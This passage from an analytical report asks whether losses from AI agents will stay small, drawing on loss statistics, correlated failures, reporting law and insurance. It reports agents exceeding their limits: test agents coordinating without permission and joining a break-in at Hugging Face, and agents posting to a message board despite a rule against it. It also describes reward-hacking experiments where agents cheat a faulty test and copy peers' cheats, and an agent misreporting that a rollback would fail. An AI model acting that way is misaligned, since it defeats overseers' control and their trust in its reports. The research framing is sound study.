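|---|---|---|
| Share of losses above $10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
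| Share of losses above $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that 199 incidents include no loss above $1 million | About 82% | Over 99.9% |
| Expected losses above $1 million in 100,000 incidents | 100 | 0.1 |

If a is 2, the average loss is $2,000, and the typical incident is a fair guide to the total. If a is 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are a tenth as common as those between $1,000 and $10,000 but ten times as large, so both groups add up to the same amount. Each larger group also adds up to that amount, so the average has no finite value. Someone could record small losses for years and still be unable to estimate the eventual total.

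The catalogue of 199 incidents by Wang, Alam and colleagues barely helps distinguish between these two possibilities. Even if none of the incidents cost more than $1 million, which is uncertain because most have no published cost, the table shows that this result is likely in either case. Someone who started with even odds between the two values would end up at about 55 to 45 in favour of the milder one. Only 72 of the incidents caused harm in the wild, and these are even weaker evidence, because there is a 93% chance that none of 72 losses would exceed $1 million even if a is 1. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 losses with none above $1 million to make a = 1 implausible.

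Medium-sized losses would settle the question sooner than waiting for a $1 million loss. About 20 of 199 losses should exceed $10,000 if a is 1, but only about two if a is 2. But few victims publish what an accident cost them, and those with large losses are probably more likely to do so, which would make the tail look heavier than it is.

The formula also has no upper limit, but restricted permissions limit how large a loss can be. An agent that can change files on only one laptop, for example, can't destroy more than the laptop holds. The forecast that losses will stay small therefore depends on people keeping those restrictions as agents become more useful.

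Knight Capital's history shows how little an earlier loss may reveal about a later one. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, and ten months later it lost about sixty times as much. The first loss occurred because one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend disaster recovery test when the market opened on Monday. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

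### Copies that fail together

Even a complete record covers only the agents and permissions of its time, and people keep trusting agents with more. A good record can encourage this. A programmer who has had no trouble with an agent for a year is more likely to give it a password for the whole account, and its next mistake could then do more damage even if the agent is no more error-prone than before.

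A short record is especially misleading about failures that happen together. If 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious agent failure in any month, and the failures are independent, about 20 companies will have had one after 20 months, and the others can learn from them. If instead all 1,000 companies run the same model, and the failure would come from a flaw in an update to it, each company's monthly risk is the same, but either all of them fail in a given month or none do. The chance of no failures in the first 20 months is then 98%, and people looking at that record would reasonably conclude that the agents were very safe.

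The CrowdStrike outage happened because all the affected computers received the same faulty file. Companies that use agents from different makers have some protection from a bad update, but perhaps not much from ordinary mistakes. When Wang and colleagues recreated old accidents, the situation affected the outcome far more than the model did, which suggests that a situation where one company's model fails will often make another's fail too.

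Wang and colleagues recreated the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which test agents began to coordinate without permission. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers. Half lacked the decryption key they needed to finish their task, which, according to a note in their files, another agent had received by mistake. One line in a settings file listed a message board that nobody had assigned to them. All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 posted requests for help, the first about a minute after the test began. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

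In a version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted to the board. No agent passed on a key, because the agents that held the keys never opened the board. In the original incident, METR found that about 1,200 agents had used such a board and 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. They involved about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

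When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

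As a rough calculation, if four agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all four will cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. If they work in turn and each sees the previous agent's accepted work, copying raises that to about once in 17. A company that tested the agents one at a time would badly underestimate the risk that all four cheat and none reports the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheat. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

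Some of the results also support the optimist's case. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on their network's second problem, so cheating did not become a general habit. A warning from an honest agent helped, especially before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other companies' models might learn to do the same, although Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

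The experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating on a test is also very different from deleting a database. The results show that agents' failures need not be independent, which weakens any estimate based on counting sessions one at a time. But the experiments don't measure how often one agent's destructive mistake would spread to others in real use.

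### Getting used to getting away with it

A clean record can also make people less careful. People in an organisation break one of its safety rules, nothing bad happens, and after a while breaking the rule becomes normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process. The classic example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which warns of a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Willison (2025) shares the concern in a piece with the same title. He had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, before a headline-grabbing case did real economic harm. The same reasoning applies to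 accidents.

If Rehberger and Willison are right, a run of small losses is weak evidence of safety and also makes people behave less safely. The Claude Code figures on automatic approval fit this pattern, since experienced users turn it on about twice as often as new ones. The figures could also mean that experienced users have learned which prompts are a waste of time. People do drop precautions that really are unnecessary, and whether this is called common sense or normalisation of deviance can depend on whether a disaster has followed.

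CrowdStrike's account suggests checking whether past successes could have exposed a flaw. The company had released four earlier updates of the same type without trouble, and it gives that as one reason for releasing the fifth. But CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st piece of information, so the program never had to read it. More updates like them would not have revealed the flaw. Similarly, a clean record from agents that never had a production password doesn't show whether agents would cause damage with one.

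### Whether safeguards grow as fast as exposure

Optimists reply that safeguards and experience grow too, so the chance of a catastrophe in each session may fall as fast as the number of sessions rises. On this view, multiplying today's failure rate by future use is as misleading as assuming that the future will resemble the past. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay is partly a prediction of this kind.

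There is good evidence that agents are getting better at avoiding known mistakes. In 23 of their replications, including one of the $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, Wang and colleagues could reproduce the reported harm only with older or weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the harm in five replications where at least four of the five other models had caused it. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, those five models caused no harm. But the simulated user approved only what the task required, and a tired person with many prompts to answer might be less strict.

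Companies learn from large failures as well. Within ten days of the deletion, GitLab was taking snapshots of its database every hour instead of once a day. CrowdStrike now releases such updates to small groups of computers first and lets customers decide when to install them. If AI companies released new models gradually too, a flaw might affect a few customers before it reached everyone, which would weaken the argument about copies failing together.

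A gradual release helps only if the fault shows up early. Knight Capital installed its new software in stages over several days. A technician missed one server, but it caused no losses during that time because the orders that triggered its old code did not arrive until 1 August. Organisations that extend an agent's authority step by step, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, could likewise miss a fault if the dangerous situation arises only at the last step.

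People also gain experience fastest with the failures that happen most often. Programmers get a lot of practice with deleted files and very little with an agent that damages hundreds of companies at once, so safeguards against the larger failure may improve more slowly. The optimist's reply is therefore most convincing for small losses, which are little disputed.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate about the company's risk controls, as a recent rule required. The reviews behind the certificate had mainly checked that the existing controls worked, and had not considered what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced Knight's $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, one of the agency's enforcement officials, said that brokers should ask what would happen if any component of their systems malfunctioned, and what would limit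 the harm. A company can ask the same questions about an AI agent that has never failed.

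## What evidence would show that the limits no longer hold

Optimists and pessimists can each fit almost any single accident to their view, whether by dismissing a ruined company as a freak case or by treating a deleted folder as a warning. The argument is testable only if they agree in advance on what would count against each premise.

The table lists one or two suggested marks for each. "Met" means there is at least one clear case, and "partly met" means known cases have some of the features but not all.

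| Premise | What would count against it | Known by December 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One agent error costs a company over $10 million | The largest agent loss with a published price is at most $441,000 | Not met |
| Size | Losses rise faster than use | Reports of failures without an attacker rose about sevenfold in a year, but nobody has measured total use | Unknown |
| Reach | One fault harms many organisations at once | One login flaw went out in over 170 applications, with one known leak | Partly met |
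| Detection | Outsiders find the damage weeks later | Anthropic took months to find its agents' break-ins; Hugging Face, an outsider, noticed OpenAI's within days | Partly met |
| Recovery | Data is lost for good despite an independent, tested backup | No clear public case | Not met |
| Recovery | An agent hinders its own interruption or the recovery | Replit's agent wrongly said a rollback would fail; an email agent ignored stop messages | Partly met |
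| Repair | The same failure returns where a fix is in place | OpenAI's test agents reached the internet again a day after testing resumed | Met |

The $10 million threshold is arbitrary. It is more than twenty times the largest AI agent loss with a dollar figure but far below Knight Capital's loss, so an error of that size would be a clear change without being a catastrophe.

Any test of whether losses are rising faster than use should count only sessions in which an agent could change a live system, because a million sessions on test projects add very little exposure.

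"Independent backup" needs a strict definition, because otherwise someone can say after any permanent loss that the backup wasn't really independent. A backup might fairly count as independent if none of the agent's passwords can open it and somebody has successfully restored data from it in the past three months. PocketOS's own backups would fail this test, as would the version history that the developer with 48,218 missing files kept on the same computer.

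An agent could still defeat a good backup by finding a second password, as the PocketOS agent found a token in a file, or by damaging data so slowly that no clean copy is left when someone notices. Slow damage seems more likely, because it doesn't require the agent to break into anything.

A failure could count as affecting "many" organisations if at least a hundred lose data or service within a week. CrowdStrike's faulty update would easily have met that threshold. The login flaw in Lovable's applications was widespread enough, but there is no evidence that it caused harm on that scale.

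The detection mark requires that an outsider find the damage, because a company that finds its own agent's damage, even late, still has some working monitoring. Anthropic found its own cases, though very late. An organisation would fully meet the mark if it learned from an outsider that an agent had been altering its records for months.

An agent can hinder a recovery without intending to. Replit's agent probably just made up its answer about whether the data could be recovered, but a founder who believed it might have thrown away recoverable data. It would be much worse if an agent disabled its own stop command during ordinary work or deleted a backup to hide a mistake, which hasn't happened in any of the prominent accidents.

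OpenAI's repair failed almost at once, but one case isn't enough to show how often this happens. Replit's separate databases and Railway's deletion delay have apparently continued to stop the errors they were built to stop. The share of repairs that still work after a year would be a better measure, but only one developer's small project has produced anything like that.

### What would strengthen the optimist's case

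The strongest evidence that the limits still hold would be a stable share of unrecoverable losses as agents gain authority. Suppose a hosting company records 1,000 mistaken deletions by agents in a year when most agents can change only one project, and 20 of the deletions (2%) are permanent. Two years later, most agents can change a customer's whole account. If about 20 of the next 1,000 deletions are permanent, the safeguards have kept up. If 40 are, the rise is probably real, because chance alone would seldom double the number in samples this large. With only 100 deletions in each period, the counts would be two and four, which are too small to distinguish a real rise from chance.

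The share of mistaken deletions that are permanent can mislead. If agents go from 1,000 mistaken deletions, 20 of them permanent, to 4,000, 40 of them permanent, the share halves from 2% to 1% while the number of customers who lost data doubles. A hosting company would need to publish both the share and the number.

Evidence of safeguards preventing losses would also help. Railway, for example, could count how often customers cancel an agent's deletion during the 48-hour delay. When the deletion was a mistake, cancelling it prevented a loss, and public catalogues contain almost no such cases.

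If an AI company released a faulty model update gradually and withdrew it after it had harmed five customers, that would be the first real sign that a fault can be contained before it reaches the thousands of companies that use the same model. It would still look like bad news, because the headlines would be about the five customers who were harmed.

### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have set marks of their own, to decide which events companies must report.

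| Term | What it covers | Who reports, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities: within 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and usually 15 for the rest |
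| "Critical safety incident" (California's SB 53) | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a frontier model, or after someone steals or tampers with its weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services: within 15 days |
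| "Catastrophic risk" (SB 53) | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Large frontier developers send summaries of their assessments of this risk from internal use, by default every three months |

The EU deadlines come from the amended law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what the terms could mean and makes recovery part of the test. A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible. This can include the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. The draft lists temporary downtime as a malfunction, but a malfunction is reportable only if it causes one of the listed harms.

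If an agent inside a high-risk hospital system wiped patient records, the provider might not know within two days whether the loss was permanent. Railway took about that long to restore PocketOS's data. Under the draft, providers in this position should file an initial report anyway, so a regulator would receive reports of some losses that turned out to be recoverable.

The draft sets a low threshold for serious property harm. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The permanent loss of a small customer database might qualify, but it is unclear whether a database counts as property.

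Most known agent failures fall outside the EU duty because it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people's credit. A general coding agent probably isn't high-risk. The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and Amazon attributes the Cost Explorer outage to "user error."

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of the duty to report serious incidents. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems and may have delayed reporting in practice.

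Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and serious property harm within 15. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests of that kind.

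California's reporting thresholds are much higher. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires reports only from developers of frontier models, which it defines as models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, these developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

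Under SB 53, a large loss counts as catastrophic only if the model also helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a coding agent deleted a $2 billion database by mistake, the loss might therefore fall outside the definition, depending on how a court interpreted "evading control".

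| Known failure | EU "serious incident"? | California "critical safety incident"? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer outage | No: AWS restored the service, and Amazon blames user error | No: no injuries, and nowhere near $1 billion |
| PocketOS deletion | No: Railway restored the data, and the agent was probably not a high-risk system | No, for the same reasons as Cost Explorer |
| $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer | Perhaps serious property harm, but probably not by a high-risk system | No: about one 2,300th of $1 billion |
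| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach under the code of practice | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and so made catastrophe more likely |

Even Knight Capital's loss was less than half of California's $1 billion threshold. Lawmakers had reasons to set it high, since reports of every deleted folder would overwhelm a small state office. But a company could lose all its customers' records without having to tell California, so an absence of critical safety incidents would be very weak evidence that the five premises hold.

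### How insurers treat losses from agents

Insurers see some losses that victims never make public, and they lose money if they misjudge the risk. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). That fits the optimist's account, but there may be more losses than claims. A shop that loses an hour of trade has no reason to make a claim, and a company with a larger loss may not be covered.

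Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. That result could still fit the description "very limited", because each professional has many clients. If each had 100 clients, and losses struck them independently, it would mean that about one client in 450 had had a loss. The survey also covers AI of every kind, not only agents.

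Cyber insurance is the most obvious cover for an agent's mistakes, since it commonly pays for lost business and the cost of restoring systems. But most policies assume a security event such as a break-in, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If an agent wipes a database using access its owner gave it, there is no attacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

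Claims Journal found that most cyber insurers have responded by clarifying how their existing wording applies rather than refusing to cover AI. The insurer QBE calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that some cyber policies now exclude AI losses or cap payouts for them.

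General liability insurance, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property, is changing faster. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, has published three optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call "personal and advertising injury". A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these clauses, though it is not yet clear how many will do so.

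*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the positions that insurers' public materials supported, 52.7% offered to cover the threat, 19.7% excluded it, and 27.5% were "silent", meaning a claim would depend on wording nobody wrote with AI in mind. These figures describe what insurers advertise, and Leung and colleagues expect the actual contracts to show less cover.

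### Whether insurers fear many claims at once

Insurers worry more about many customers having losses at once than about any single loss. Insurance works because most customers don't have accidents in the same year, so everyone's premiums can cover the few who do. That fails if thousands of companies rely on one model and it goes wrong for all of them. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this build-up of losses across insurers, and they consider the build-up the one really new problem that AI poses for insurance.

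One specialist insurer, AIUC, advertises cover for AI agents of up to $50 million, over a hundred times the largest agent loss with a known dollar figure. Insurers could pay one such claim without much trouble, but 200 claims for the full amount would cost $10 billion, and the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

Other parts of the industry share the concern. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, warns of simultaneous losses across industries and countries. Doyle wants to understand better how AI risks add up. According to Verisk's Jenny Soubra, cited in Claims Journal, one exclusion under discussion concerns a single model that contributes to losses at many organisations.

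Insurers' fear of widespread catastrophic losses from AI is not evidence that such losses are close. Cyber specialists quoted in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* think they are unlikely in the near term. Insurers have so little claims data that their fear must come mostly from reasoning and experience with other risks. They also have a commercial interest in caution, since they can charge more for a risk that everyone considers uncertain.

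Many insurers will cover an AI agent accident at one company, which fits the premise that typical losses are tolerable. They are much less willing to cover the failure of a shared model, which could harm many companies at once. If several insurers began to cover such failures at an ordinary price, after a few years of claims, that would be better evidence that losses are bounded than another year without a major reported failure.

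### Who has the missing figures

Catalogues of public reports can't supply these readings, however carefully researchers compile them. Kumar and colleagues found too little information on the size of financial losses to analyse them. Their registry also counts each event once, whether it harmed one company or a thousand, so the count could stay level while each failure harmed more companies. Because they searched in English, they may have missed failures reported in other languages.

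The paper compares its registry with the voluntary system through which pilots and others report safety problems to NASA. NASA warns that those reports can't show how often problems occur or give a reliable trend, even though reporting has been customary in aviation for far longer than in software.

Public records are also slow and sometimes wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) covers the Cost Explorer outage, but its editors created the entry in April 2026, nearly four months after the event. An automatic classifier listed AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. Anyone relying on the OECD entry for PocketOS would count restored data as lost.

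The companies that run databases and cloud services can best measure recovery. They know how many deletions customers regret, how many they reverse and how old the restored copies are. But they often can't tell whether a person or an agent sent the command, because many agents use their owner's password. If each agent had its own identity, a hosting company could calculate almost directly the share of agent-caused losses that are unrecoverable.

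AI laboratories can count sessions and see which tools an agent used, so they could estimate how often agents work on live systems. But they usually can't tell whether a customer recovered lost data the next day. Someone would have to combine their figures with a hosting company's, without exposing customers' private work.

Insurers could provide data on the size of losses. Small losses rarely lead to claims, so insurers' files would be a poor guide to the typical accident, but they would be well suited to measuring how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. For the data to be useful, insurers would have to record whether an agent was involved. Saini reports that Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, told analysts that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss.

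Regulators could require companies to share regular figures on near misses, which would show how often safeguards work but which companies have little reason to volunteer. The EU's code of practice already defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Companies that sign the code agree to report any patterns they detect that are probably connected to a serious incident, such as data on near misses, but they provide this data only as part of a report on an incident that did happen.

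California's first public summary is due from January 2027. It will contain only anonymous totals, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore have no right under that law to see whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report about the summer's break-ins. The summary may well show no incidents, but an agent could have wiped every database mentioned so far without being counted in it.
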